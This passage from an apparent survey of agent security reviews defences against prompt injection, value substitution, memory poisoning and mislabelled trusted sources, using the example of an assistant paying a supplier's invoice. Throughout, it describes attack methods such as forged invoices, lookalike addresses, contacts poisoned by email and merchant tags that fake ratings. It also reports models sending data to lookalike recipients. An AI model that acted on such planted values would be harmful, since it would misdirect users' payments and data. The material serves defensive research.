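The run-time check has a more serious limit outside the benchmark. A real tool may send a message or move money before ContractGuard inspects its output. Discarding the undeclared effect keeps it from influencing later decisions but does not undo the message or transfer. For such tools, Iyer and Babu recommend an additional control before the call, such as a dry run, a sandbox with narrow permissions or human confirmation.

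### Claims that carry their grounds

ContractGuard compares a tool's declaration with a copy that somebody prepared in advance. Nobody can prepare a reference copy of everything an agent might claim during a task. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, has the agent attach the grounds for each important claim, so that an auditor can repeat the check later. The name comes from classical Indian philosophy and means a source of valid knowledge. The design has four types of claim:

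| Type | Grounds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observation or a structured record | Fetch the record and compare the field |
| Citation | A source | Fetch the source and compare the quoted text |
| Inference | Earlier claims | Repeat the reasoning |
| Analogy | A known case | Recompute the similarity |

Every attestation records the claim, its type, who made it and when. A citation adds the source's location, the exact excerpt and the time of retrieval. The attestation also carries a digest of the source, a short value that is computed from the content and changes if the content changes. A check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

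For measurements and citations, ordinary code can do the whole check and will always return the same answer for the same claim and source. For inferences and analogies, the answer is repeatable only if the checker is itself deterministic, such as a theorem prover. When a hosted language model does the checking, an auditor can repeat the query but may get a different answer. If the agent doesn't record an analogy's similarity score, "verified" means only that the software computed one, however low.

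Suppose Ana's assistant claims that Bob's invoice lists a certain account number. This is a citation, so a checker fetches the email again, confirms that its digest hasn't changed and finds the number in the text. It returns "verified", as it would for an invoice that an intruder sent from Bob's mailbox. Kadaboina explicitly excludes protection against someone who fabricates content in a source they control. A measurement claim checked against the bank's own record of the account holder would be much better evidence, because the intruder can't write to that record. The improvement comes from using a different source, which the claim's type doesn't guarantee.

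Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores every state a specification allows, to test rules such as "each claim reaches at most one final outcome". It found no violations in 38,563 states. This is good evidence that the specified record-keeping is consistent, but it doesn't show that the records would prevent a wrong payment. Kadaboina also reports a small pilot in which language models reviewed code, but says the pilot doesn't by itself validate the design.

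### Signed instructions and signed history

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use signatures to control what an agent may do next. As an agent works, it turns the user's request into further instructions, which they call derived prompts. Each authenticated prompt contains its text, a policy and a signature, as well as information about the prompt it came from and about the user's original request. The policy has a set of allowed resources A, a set of denied resources D and some constraints, such as read-only access. The system combines the policies of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation:

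A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

It also applies the tightest of their constraints, so permissions can only shrink along a chain of prompts, as with the request-derived authority described earlier. If Ana's original policy denies access to her passwords, nothing her assistant derives from it can grant that access.

Authenticated context protects the agent's history in a similar way. The system binds each history to one user or agent and updates a running digest after every operation:

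H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ signature on the call ‖ result)

SHA256 is a standard digest function, and ‖ means concatenation. Inserting or changing an entry breaks the chain. Each call also carries a sequence number, so the system rejects any reused call. The history can hold attestations that particular steps have finished, so a payment tool could refuse to run until the history contains a signed approval of the payee.

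An intruder's invoice would pass all of these checks. The mail tool returned the email, so it enters the history as a genuine result. The assistant then derives an instruction to pay the intruder's account and signs it with its key. Every signature is valid, so the payment goes through if Ana's policy allows payments to new accounts. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system doesn't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and that a faulty policy produces faulty decisions.

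They report that the system detected 100% of attacks across six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The paper gives one representative attack per category but defers the full evaluation to appendices, so the number of trials behind the 100% is unclear. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the implementation builds on the MACAW platform. One of the six categories also depends on an optional check, possibly done by a language model, that measures how far an instruction has drifted from the original request. The paper classes this check as advisory, so the proofs about signatures and policies don't support that part of the result.

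The table compares what the three designs vouch for.

| | ContractGuard | Pramana | Authenticated context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever signs the tool's declaration | The agent that makes the claim | The agent and tool that sign an operation |
| Claim | What the tool needs and does, and how risky it is | A measurement, citation, inference or analogy | The operation took place |
| Time | Not part of the check | Time of the claim, and of retrieval for citations | Position in the sequence |
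| Verification | Signature, reference copy and run-time output | Repeat the check against the source | Signatures and the chain of digests |

Pramana would let an auditor see afterwards that the account number came from Bob's mailbox, and authenticated context could enforce a rule that somebody must approve the payee first. Ana would benefit from using both together, but she would still need an issuer that knows who holds the account.

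### Asking the authoritative source

An attestation can be true without establishing the fact a decision depends on. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that buy or create resources such as computing capacity, accounts and credentials. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computing instance. The price, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the provider has returned an administrator's credential with access to external networks.

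Two purchases can produce identical payment and delivery records while the resources behind them have different powers. A monitor that sees only those records must treat both purchases alike, so it will either accept the dangerous one or refuse the safe one. Zhu and Wang prove this formally and therefore add a separate decision after delivery:

1. The system puts the returned resource in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
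2. A resolver reads the provider's authenticated record and determines what the resource can really do.
3. The system compares the result with the current policy and with the resources the agent already holds.
4. If the resource passes, the agent receives an indirect reference to it and never sees the raw credential.

A refund also needs separate treatment. It returns the money, but the credential may still work.

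Sometimes the resolver can't read a required field. It may then use an upper limit, provided that the limit holds for every state the evidence allows. If z is the provider's actual state and f the missing field, the limit ub has to satisfy

value of f in z′ ≤ ub_f(z)

for every state z′ that is consistent with the same evidence. If an unreadable spending limit can't exceed 500 dollars on any account of that type, the resolver can assume 500 dollars. If no such limit exists, it must reject the resource. This works for quantities and sets of permissions. It doesn't help much with identities, because "at most Bob" isn't a meaningful description of who holds an account.

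Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, deal with missing facts in engineering, where agents change designs that factories may later build. Let V* be the set of confirmed violations and U* the set of required facts that remain unknown. Their rule is:

- If V* isn't empty, reject the action.
- If V* is empty but U* isn't, hold the action until someone supplies the missing facts.
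- If both are empty, accept the action only if the list of required checks is itself complete.

The condition on the last case matters because a program that performs no checks finds no violations. If Ana's bank reports that the name doesn't match the account, the gate should reject the payment. If the bank returns no name, the gate should hold the payment, because treating a missing name as a match would let the payment through during an outage at the bank.

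### Changes between the check and the use

Even a complete and correct answer can become outdated. Suppose the assistant confirms Bob's account at 9:00, the bank then closes it, and Ana approves the payment at 11:00. The check and the approval were both correct when they happened, but the gate would rely on a fact that is no longer true.

Wang and colleagues' system repeats the comparison just before an action takes effect. In a fixed order, it checks whether the object is still the version the agent examined, whether the permission covers the action, and whether the request duplicates an earlier one. An outdated object fails the check even if the permission hasn't expired. Before a new design enters the official record, the system also compares the current objects, the design's content and the rules with those it evaluated. If any of them has changed, the agent has to redo the affected work.

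Zhu and Wang combine single-use permits with version numbers, called epochs, that change when a policy, identity or revocation list changes. The system rechecks the epochs and uses up the permit in the same indivisible step that accepts the effect, so no change can occur between the check and the effect, and two calls can't share a permit. In a test with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe sequences caused an unauthorised request to start a container, and both harmless sequences completed. Zhu and Wang specified the sequences themselves, so the test mainly shows that the implementation follows its rules.

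The guarantee requires the outside service to support such an indivisible step, and Zhu and Wang exclude services that don't. Many payment services may not accept an instruction like "pay only if this account still belongs to Bob". For older engineering systems, Wang and colleagues suggest locks or later reconciliation, leaving the outcome unresolved if nobody can confirm it. They also warn against repeating a call after a network timeout without first checking with the service what happened to the original. Without that check, Ana's assistant could pay Bob twice.

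### The adapter that always reported a match

These checks also fail if software misreads the authoritative source. Wang and colleagues found a serious fault in one of their own adapters, the code that translates a tool's output into the fields a gate reads.

In their experiment, a language model proposed design steps and adapters ran real design software. Some tasks involved a metal bracket with four mounting holes, which had to keep its mounting interface. The runs put 49 designs into the official record, 18 of them brackets. For all 18, a field in the stored design record marked the interface as not preserved. The adapter ignored this field and reported a match every time.

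A separate audit script passed 17 of the 18. It had a different fault, which was to treat the distance a hole had moved as its distance from the edge of the plate. In one design, a hole moved 15.5 mm to the right, from 105 mm to 120.5 mm, on a plate about 120 mm long. With a hole radius of 3.2 mm, the remaining clearance was

120 − 120.5 − 3.2 = −3.7 mm

The requirement was at least 4 mm, and the centre of this hole lay beyond the end of the plate.

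The digests of all 18 design files matched, so the records referred to the right files, which nobody had altered since. A signature on each record would also have been valid. The designs got through because the adapter discarded an accurate negative fact. The same could happen to Ana if her bank correctly replied that the name didn't match and the code connecting the bank to her assistant wrote "confirmed" anyway.

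Wang and colleagues repaired the adapter and replayed the stored records without running the agents again. The adapter now reported a mismatch for all 18 brackets, and the gate refused them. The gate accepted a normal bracket with 11.8 mm of clearance. The clearances come from the software's records of how it generated each design, not from measurements of the finished geometry. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues decline to treat 18 out of 49 as a failure rate. The result shows that the repair works for this fault, but other adapters may have different faults.

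To prevent similar errors, they propose that every important fact should be sent with its exact meaning, its unit, the version of the object it describes and the method of observation. The receiving program must treat an unfamiliar value as unknown, and it must keep a confirmed violation even if other fields are missing. Under these rules, an unrecognised reply from Ana's bank would hold the payment, and a recorded mismatch would stop it. Their prototypes don't yet enforce these rules everywhere.

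## Turning an untrusted value into a trusted one

Holding a payment is right when a fact is missing or contradictory, but Ana also needs her genuine bills paid. A strict gate blocks every payment whose account number came from an email, but a new supplier's number may appear nowhere else.

Seip and colleagues encountered this problem in a test with no attack. A user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to a shop and use the correct account number, which appears only on a page that the agent treats as untrusted. An unprotected agent completes the task, but theirs fails because it has no trusted source to check the number against. They consider such tasks impossible to complete safely.

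In other tasks, the agent can check an untrusted value against other sources. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Anyone could have written the post, but the agent can check the name against sources outside the forum. It needs a way to accept the name without trusting the post.

### Endorsement and declassification

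Endorsement relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Its confidentiality counterpart is declassification, which relabels a secret value so that more people may read it. If Ana tells her assistant to send Bob her bank balance, the software must declassify the balance before sending it. Both operations move information in a direction that the flow relation forbids, so designers must add them as explicit exceptions.

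Both operations change a value's label but not the value itself. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) defines a small programming language in which `declassify` returns its input with only the label changed. The new label's reliability therefore depends entirely on the reason for changing it.

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification, under which an attacker may influence neither what a system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers and colleagues illustrate it with a program that copies a secret z into a public variable y:

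```
if x then y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases the secret, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what it releases. If Ana's assistant sent her balance to anyone who asked for it by email, the email would correspond to x and the release wouldn't be robust. A robust system releases the same information whatever the attacker does, so its designer can judge the releases by studying the system without an attacker.

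The condition was too strict for many useful programs, so Myers and colleagues added an endorsement operation and a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data have limited influence on what the program releases.

Seip and colleagues apply the idea to agents and spell out what it requires of a check. In robust endorsement, the value under test may influence neither the expectation it has to meet nor the procedure that compares the two. It may influence only whether they match. Written as a formula, the check accepts a value v only if

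n(v) ∈ E(s)

Here n is a fixed clean-up step, such as removing spaces, and E(s) is the set of acceptable values derived from trusted sources s. Because E(s) doesn't depend on v, an outsider can make the check fail but can't make it accept a value outside the set.

Asking a second language model whether "termcolor" is the right package doesn't meet this condition, because the model has to read the candidate, and a candidate can contain an argument for accepting it.

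### Letting the user endorse data once

The user is the simplest authority to ask. Prudentia's planner can ask for the user's approval when it opens an untrusted variable. If the user agrees, the planner can read the data without tainting its context.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner opens the email without endorsement, but endorsing the email lets the agent carry out every item after one question.

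Prudentia's planner can skip the request when no consequential call will follow. Kolluri and colleagues credit this choice with reducing approvals by a factor of up to 2.5 on data-dependent AgentDojo tasks. They left out an equivalent request to declassify data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Ana may be happy for Carla, but not Bob, to see her balance, so asking her about a particular message suits her better than asking her to approve a general release.

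Asking users to endorse values can cause confirmation fatigue, the habit of clicking yes described earlier, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. Endorsement helps by reducing the number of questions, but each question covers more. If an outsider adds an eleventh item to the to-do list, a user who approves calls one at a time will see it as a separate request. A user who endorses the whole email has to notice the item in the text, because once the email is endorsed, the agent acts on the item without asking again.

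User endorsement isn't robust in Seip and colleagues' sense either. The user judges the data by reading it, so a convincing email can influence that judgment. In Prudentia, software uses the labels to decide when a call needs approval, and an attacker can't switch that off. But the attacker may still influence what the approval prompt displays. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work, but suggest showing the data's labels and origin, because the attacker can't alter the labels.

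For a single invoice, endorsement saves Ana no work, because she answers one question about an account number either way. If she does endorse something, she could endorse only the extracted number, which would vouch for much less than endorsing Bob's whole email.

### Limiting the answer to a small type

FIDES has another exception, which doesn't involve the user. The planner asks the quarantined model a question and fixes the form of the answer in advance. Costa and colleagues order these forms, or types, by how much information they can carry:

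bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A Boolean is a yes-or-no answer, an enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a string can hold any text. FIDES attaches the type to the security label, and the join works on each part separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Here ℓ is the security label and μ the type. A yes-or-no answer about Bob's email gets the label ((U, L), bool), assuming the email is public. The answer remains untrusted, but a policy may allow consequential actions to depend on it because an outsider has influenced only one bit. A free-text answer from the same email would get ((U, L), string), and the policy would reject it.

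In the earlier example of a calendar event that depends on a meeting request, the exception works like this:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which stay hidden in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, with a Boolean.
3. The planner opens that answer and sees only "yes" or "no".
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
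5. The planner creates the event with that variable, without reading the details.

Costa and colleagues argue that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection, which is true in the sense that one bit can't contain a new instruction. The planner they ran on AgentDojo didn't include type-limited answers, so their results there don't test the exception.

Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to steer a planner into a harmful branch. Suppose Ana says, "Pay Bob if his email says the work is finished." Whoever wrote the email decides with a single bit whether the payment happens. A small type limits how many branches an outsider can choose between, but not how much damage each branch does. The number of branches also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 paths.

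A more direct weakness of larger types is that they allow value substitution, a data-flow attack that replaces a value with another of the same type. For example, a type for eight-digit account numbers allows a hundred million values, and an attacker could replace the intended account number with any of the others.

Seip and colleagues wrote 78 test tasks of this kind, where the false value might be a lookalike email address, another person's username or the wrong software repository. An unprotected agent using Qwen3.8-27B adopted the false value in at least one of three runs on 43.6% of the tasks. Newer commercial models can make the same mistake. On ten hard tasks drawn from several test suites, Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a confidential report to a lookalike of the intended colleague, even with its provider's safety classifiers running. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed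 every task.

To see what endorsement adds, Seip and colleagues also removed the endorsement tools and the policy gate from their agent and showed type-limited answers directly to the planner. Attacks succeeded on about three of the 78 value-substitution tasks (3.8%). Hiding the untrusted text evidently prevents most of the harm even when the values go unchecked. This was a single run that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from endorsement alone.

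### Comparing the value with a trusted expectation

The endorsement channel of Seip and colleagues (October 2026) uses types too, but a suitable type only makes a value eligible for a check. Their agent, SA-CUA, works through a screen and hides its untrusted regions from the planner. When the task needs something from a hidden region, the channel works as follows:

1. The quarantined model reads the screen and returns a value of the requested type. Software rejects free text and anything that doesn't fit the type.
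2. The planner receives a variable name and can't see the value.
3. The planner chooses a source for the expectation, and a component that never sees the candidate derives the expectation from that source.
4. Ordinary code compares the two for equality, after differences in format have been removed.
5. If they match, the software relabels the value as trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise the value stays hidden and the planner can't use it in a consequential action.

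The source has to suit the value. The table lists the main sources, with an example of each from the tests and how it could help with Bob's invoice.

| Source of the expectation | Example from the tests | Could it confirm Bob's account number? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | An email address the user typed | Only if Ana typed the number |
| A model's own knowledge, without sight of the screen | The name of a well-known package | No |
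| A short list the planner wrote from trusted context | One of five acceptable packages | Only if the planner already has the number |
| A registry that only its maintainers can edit | A program in the Ubuntu archive | No |
| A new search on an approved website | The repository that fits a description | Only if an approved site publishes it |
| The user's contacts or a trusted file | A colleague's address, a supplier's address | Yes, if the record includes bank details |

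A registry can confirm a name only if outsiders can't add names to it. A name in the Ubuntu archive therefore counts as confirmed, but one on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, doesn't, because anybody can register a name there. Similarly, the planner has to form a search query from trusted context, because otherwise whoever wrote the forum post could use the query to choose the evidence.

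When the task leaves a value open, such as a version number, the agent may accept anything with the right form. This is weaker than the other sources because it checks only the value's type, with no independent expectation to compare it against, so an outsider could use it to choose an old version. In one example, Seip and colleagues also compare the version with the official list of releases, which ensures that it exists but not that it is a good one.

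The channel also lets an outsider control one bit, namely whether the check passes. This is acceptable only if the agent does nothing harmful after a failure. In one run, a forum thread offered a repository address with a slightly altered owner's name. This conflicted with what the model remembered and with the results of a first search. A second search confirmed the address that the model remembered, and the agent downloaded the genuine software. The failed check had signalled a problem to the planner, which did not use the false address.

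Yes-or-no answers don't fit this scheme, because there is rarely anything to compare them with. SA-CUA therefore doesn't allow such questions to be put to the quarantined model. Instead, the planner can have software search the screen for an already trusted value.

### How the endorsement channel performed

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an adaptation of CaMeL for agents that use a screen. Like CaMeL, CaMeL-CUA writes its plan in advance. The table gives results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner in all three agents. Completion is averaged over the runs, while an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

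| Test tasks | Unprotected: completed / attacks | CaMeL-CUA: completed / attacks | SA-CUA: completed / attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 with an attack inside content the task needs | 95.4% / 46.2% | 18.5% / 0% | 86.2% / 0% |
| 78 with value substitution | 53.4% / 43.6% | 18.8% / 0% | 50.9% / 0% |
| 42 with an attack the task can avoid | 81.7% / 4.8% | 61.1% / 0% | 88.9% / 0% |
| 99 on websites, without attacks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |
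| 36 mostly on desktop programs, without attacks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |

On the first group, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks and CaMeL-CUA completed 18.5%. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, they completed 81.5% and 27.7%. No attack succeeded against either system in either comparison. Both systems used the same planner model in each comparison, but SA-CUA also used GPT-5.6-Luna in every run to propose the rules for masking the screen.

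Without attacks, however, SA-CUA scored about 40 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent on the website tasks. Some of those tasks require acting on information that nothing else can confirm, and in others the agent couldn't navigate a masked screen. In successful runs, SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many planner tokens as the unprotected agent and cost 4.2 times as much with caching.

The value-substitution results depend strongly on the application. With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 83% of the forum tasks but only 8% of those in the email program Thunderbird. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it completed 36% of the email tasks. The email tasks are the closest to Ana's. In some, the agent collects invoices from named suppliers and can check the senders against a file that lists the open invoices and the addresses they should come from. SA-CUA never adopted a false value, but it usually failed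 to finish. These tasks also require the agent only to identify whose invoice it is, not to pay the account printed on it.

### What the design assumes about sources and wording

SA-CUA relies on the user's list of trusted websites and email contacts. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks that would change whether a source on the list is trustworthy, so the attack success rate of zero holds only while the list is right. They also trust the planner model's own knowledge.

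Seip and colleagues designed the value-substitution tasks so that the agent could derive the correct value from something it trusts, such as the user's words, a file the user wrote or a directory entry. This is a reasonable way to test whether the channel works, but it leaves out cases such as a new supplier whose account number appears only on an invoice.

The request often supplies the expectation that a value is checked against, so its wording matters. Before a task starts, a classifier judges whether the request describes the necessary values well enough to check them. "Install the package that prints coloured output" passes even though it doesn't name the package. "Follow the instructions on screen" fails because it contains nothing to compare the screen with, and the agent asks the user to be more specific. The classifier runs on the same model as the planner, so this step relies on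 a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

In the first group of tasks, Seip and colleagues used three levels of detail. The percentages are completion rates with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Wording of the request | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Names the value and the procedure | 37.3% | 98.7% |
| Describes what the value should do | 9.0% | 83.3% |
| Leaves the value to the untrusted content | 2.4% | 69.0% |

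The last row compares the agents unequally, because the classifier flagged all the vague requests and SA-CUA then automatically received the descriptive versions, while the other agents apparently kept the vague ones. The reported percentages imply that 14 of the 65 tasks had vague requests. On the other 51, SA-CUA completed about 91% and CaMeL-CUA about 23%, so the gap is large even without the substitution. The middle row is the best test of endorsement, because the agent hardly needs the screen when the request already names the value.

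Ana's request would probably fall between the last two levels. "The invoice in Bob's latest email" identifies the supplier, which is enough to look up an expected account if a trusted record of it exists. But the request doesn't include the expected amount.

### Checking the invoice against a supplier record

Suppose Ana keeps a record of her suppliers' bank details, and only she can edit it. A robust check of Bob's invoice would go like this:

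1. The mail tool returns the invoice with an untrusted label, and the planner doesn't see the text.
2. The quarantined model extracts the account number into a variable.
3. Separate code looks up "Bob" in the supplier record, using the name from Ana's request.
4. The code removes spaces from both numbers and compares them.
5. If they match, the number becomes trusted and the payment passes a policy that requires a trusted payee. If they differ, the assistant holds the payment and tells Ana.

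In step 3, both the record and the choice of entry have to come from trusted sources. If the code chose the entry using the supplier name or reference printed on the invoice, the sender could direct it to a different entry. A sender who was already one of Ana's suppliers could then have his own account confirmed for a payment meant for Bob.

| Situation | Result of the check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
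| Genuine invoice, record up to date | Match | Bob gets paid |
| An intruder's account on the invoice | Mismatch | Assistant holds the payment |
| Bob has changed banks | Mismatch | Assistant holds a genuine payment until Ana updates the record |
| Bob is a new supplier | No entry | Nothing to compare, so the number stays untrusted |
| An intruder's account on the invoice and in the record | Match | The intruder gets paid |

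If the record holds exactly one account for Bob, a match with the invoice gives the assistant no new account number, since the assistant could have taken the number directly from the record. The comparison is still useful because a mismatch reveals either a fraud or an outdated entry. If Bob has two recorded accounts, the assistant can also use the invoice to choose between them, but not to add another.

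The amount needs a separate check, for example against a purchase order. Without a purchase order, Ana could set a payment limit, which would cap the loss from an inflated invoice but not detect the inflation.

The last row of the table is the dangerous case. If an outsider can edit the record, he can influence the expectation, and the endorsement is no longer robust. The comparison still works, and its result doesn't reveal the problem. Ana is then worse off than with no endorsement, because a strict gate would have stopped the untrusted number but lets the endorsed one through.

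An outsider can gain this influence without breaking into anything. Some companies let suppliers update their own bank details on a website, and some accounting programs save the details from incoming invoices. With such a program, a forged invoice could fill in the entry that the next forged invoice has to match. To prevent this, the lookup has to return the label of whoever could have written the entry, and the check has to refuse to use an untrusted entry as the expected value.

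Whether Bob counts as an outsider depends on whose interests the check protects. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends early work on robustness, which assumed one idealised attacker, to systems whose parties distrust one another. Ana may reasonably let Bob choose where she sends his money, but Bob may not want his bookkeeper Erik, who can edit the same invoices, to make that choice. If Bob can change his entry in the record with a link sent to his mailbox, an intruder in that mailbox can alter both the invoice and the entry, so comparing them adds no protection.

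An attestation from Bob's bank could supply a better expectation if the intruder can't influence the bank's answer. If a new supplier has no attestation, Ana has to confirm the account number herself, preferably by calling a phone number that didn't come from the email. Her assistant shouldn't automatically save the account she approves, because if she made a mistake, the assistant would check every later invoice against the wrong account.

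## Trusted labels on content that outsiders control

If an outsider can edit Ana's supplier record, the check on Bob's invoice fails even though every program works correctly. Other labelled stores can fail in the same way, because a gate compares a label with a policy and cannot test whether the label is true.

Let W(v) be the set of people who could have determined or influenced a value v, and let O be the outsiders whom the policy distrusts. A trusted label on v is correct only if

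W(v) ∩ O = ∅

If this intersection isn't empty, the value is mislabelled. The gate can read the label but can't work out W(v), which depends on how the value got into the store, perhaps years before the task began.

### A contact entry that came from an email

Suppose Ana's mail program automatically saves people who write to her as contacts. The developer of her assistant has given the contacts tool a trusted label, on the assumption that people type their own contacts. Ana's task could then go wrong like this:

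1. Somebody who isn't her supplier writes to her under the display name "Bob", and the mail program saves the name and address.
2. Later, Ana asks her assistant to pay Bob's invoice and send him a confirmation. The planner looks up "Bob", a name that comes from her request.
3. The contacts tool returns the other sender's address with a trusted label.
4. The gate finds that the decision to send and the recipient are both trusted, so it lets the message through.

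If the planner had copied the address from the email itself, the address would have been labelled untrusted and the gate would have stopped the message. Instead, the address became trusted by passing through the address book, which amounts to endorsement without a check. If the address book also holds bank details, the payment can go wrong in the same way.

The false label also weakens protections that act before the gate. FIDES hides untrusted fields from the planner but shows it trusted ones. If the sender could also fill in a notes field on the contact, the planner would read that text, and FIDES would still treat its later decisions as trusted. A single false label can therefore let an outsider influence which tools the planner calls, as well as their arguments.

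### Trust gained by crossing an interface

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a general form of this error. It uses the philosophical term "warrant" for whatever connects a claim to the facts that make it true. In semantic laundering, a claim with weak warrant passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as well supported, even though no step added a new observation or a validated rule of inference.

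They compare this to the Gettier problem in philosophy, in which a person has a justified true belief, but the justification is unrelated to what makes the belief true. Gettier's cases depend on luck, whereas an agent's software can produce this mismatch every time.

Their main example is an agent that consults an "expert" tool which is really a second language model. They argue that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions:

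- The system handles the agent's claims and the tools' results as the same kind of statement.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation.
- Statements from models can influence which claims it accepts.

In the paper's short proof, one model makes a claim and a second model comments on it through a tool. The system records the comment as an observation, which then supports the original claim. Using a better second model doesn't prevent this. The second assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often agents make this error.

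As a remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar propose dividing tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return facts about the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce claims that the system must never accept as observations.

These classes would stop a model's opinion from counting as evidence, but they wouldn't help Ana. A contacts lookup is a database query, so the stranger's address would count as an observation. The lookup shows what the address book contains, but not who wrote the entry.

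### Stores with several authors

Many of the stores that an assistant reads contain text from both the owner and outsiders.

| Store | Typically under the owner's or operator's control | Often open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | Entries the owner typed | Entries saved from incoming mail |
| Calendar | Events the owner created | Title and description of an invitation |
| Support tickets | Status, assigned staff | The customer's description and comments |
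| Shared file | The owner's own edits | Edits by anyone else with access |
| Shop listing | The platform's rating | The merchant's description, customer reviews |

The attacks in the AgentDyn benchmark use several kinds of content that outsiders control, including calendar-event descriptions, product reviews in search results and comments on code repository issues, according to *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026).

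If a store has only one label, that label has to be the join of the labels on all its fields, so one field that outsiders can write makes the whole store untrusted. A developer who labels Ana's address book trusted because she typed most of it is therefore mislabeling it if outsiders can write any of the rest. Labeling it untrusted is inconvenient, though, because the assistant would then have to ask Ana before writing to people she has known for years.

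Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured a failure called trusted-tool echo, in which a trusted tool returns content that an outsider controls. One group of defences in the study records where each item came from and allows an action if the record leads back to a trusted source. Louck tested a strict version on three models, refusing any action whose record was inconclusive. This cut the success rate of attacks that went through the agent's own summaries from 78% to zero, but trusted-tool echo still succeeded in 74% of cases, because the value really had come from a trusted tool and the record was therefore conclusive. The strict version also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

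Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, separate a tool's identity from the quality of its output. In their system, a trusted tool's label shows only which tool replied. If that tool has read external data, its output takes the external data's lower label.

Louck's own system applies a similar rule at each call. A result gets the lowest label among the arguments and stored memories used in the call, and it can count as trusted only if the tool is also on a list of authoritative sources. This works without any knowledge of the tool's internals. But the only input to Ana's lookup is the name "Bob", which she supplied, so if the address book is on the list, the stranger's address is still labeled trusted. The system can catch this error only if the mail program labels the individual entry when creating it.

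### A field believed beyond its author's role

An agent can correctly identify who wrote a field and still trust too much of its content. In the main example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user asks for a dish from the highest-rated restaurant. The platform sets the ratings, but each merchant writes the tags on its own listing. One merchant uses a tag to claim a higher rating than the platform's. If the agent relies on the tag, it orders from that merchant, which the platform rates 3.9, instead of from a restaurant rated 4.5.

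The tag contains no instruction, and the order looks like what the user wanted, so a reviewer that compares the order with the request and the conversation will probably approve it. Kariyappa and colleagues call this a state-corruption attack because it corrupts the agent's picture of the world, and the agent then acts sensibly on that picture. The merchant's claim would be out of place even if it were true, because merchants have no authority to set the platform's ratings. In Ana's case, a third party might write that Bob has changed banks, but that sender can speak only for themselves and has no authority to announce Bob's new account number.

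PIPES, published in August 2026, screens each tool result before the agent reads it. The name stands for Provenance-Informed, Prior-Enforced Screening. A language model makes two checks. The content must be of the kind that the field is meant to hold, and it must not contradict or override a more trusted source. For tools with stable fields, the screening works as follows:

1. Software splits the result into its fields.
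2. Ordinary code checks fields with fixed formats, such as numbers, and PIPES then uses them as trusted reference values.
3. For each free-text field, a contract written in advance specifies who controls the field and what it may describe. The model compares the field with its contract and with the reference values.
4. Software removes any field that fails. An operator could have it warn the agent, block the whole result or ask the user instead.

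Emails and web pages are too varied for fixed contracts, so PIPES derives the expected content from the earlier steps of the task. If the agent has opened the inbox to fetch a login code from GitHub, PIPES removes messages from other senders that don't fit that purpose.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 60 attack cases from AgentDyn and 135 built from VitaBench, a benchmark of delivery, in-store and travel tasks. The attacker controlled one field or passage and had up to ten attempts per case. After each failure, the attacker could read the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict. The table shows the published results averaged over six groups of tasks.

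| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attacks succeeding / tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks succeeding / tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 90.6% | 21.6% / 84.0% |
| A model that reviews each action | 21.0% / 82.5% | 14.8% / 76.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 33.7% / 91.2% | 10.7% / 83.6% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% / 83.1% | 7.1% / 79.5% |
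| PIPES | 2.3% / 92.5% | 1.1% / 86.5% |

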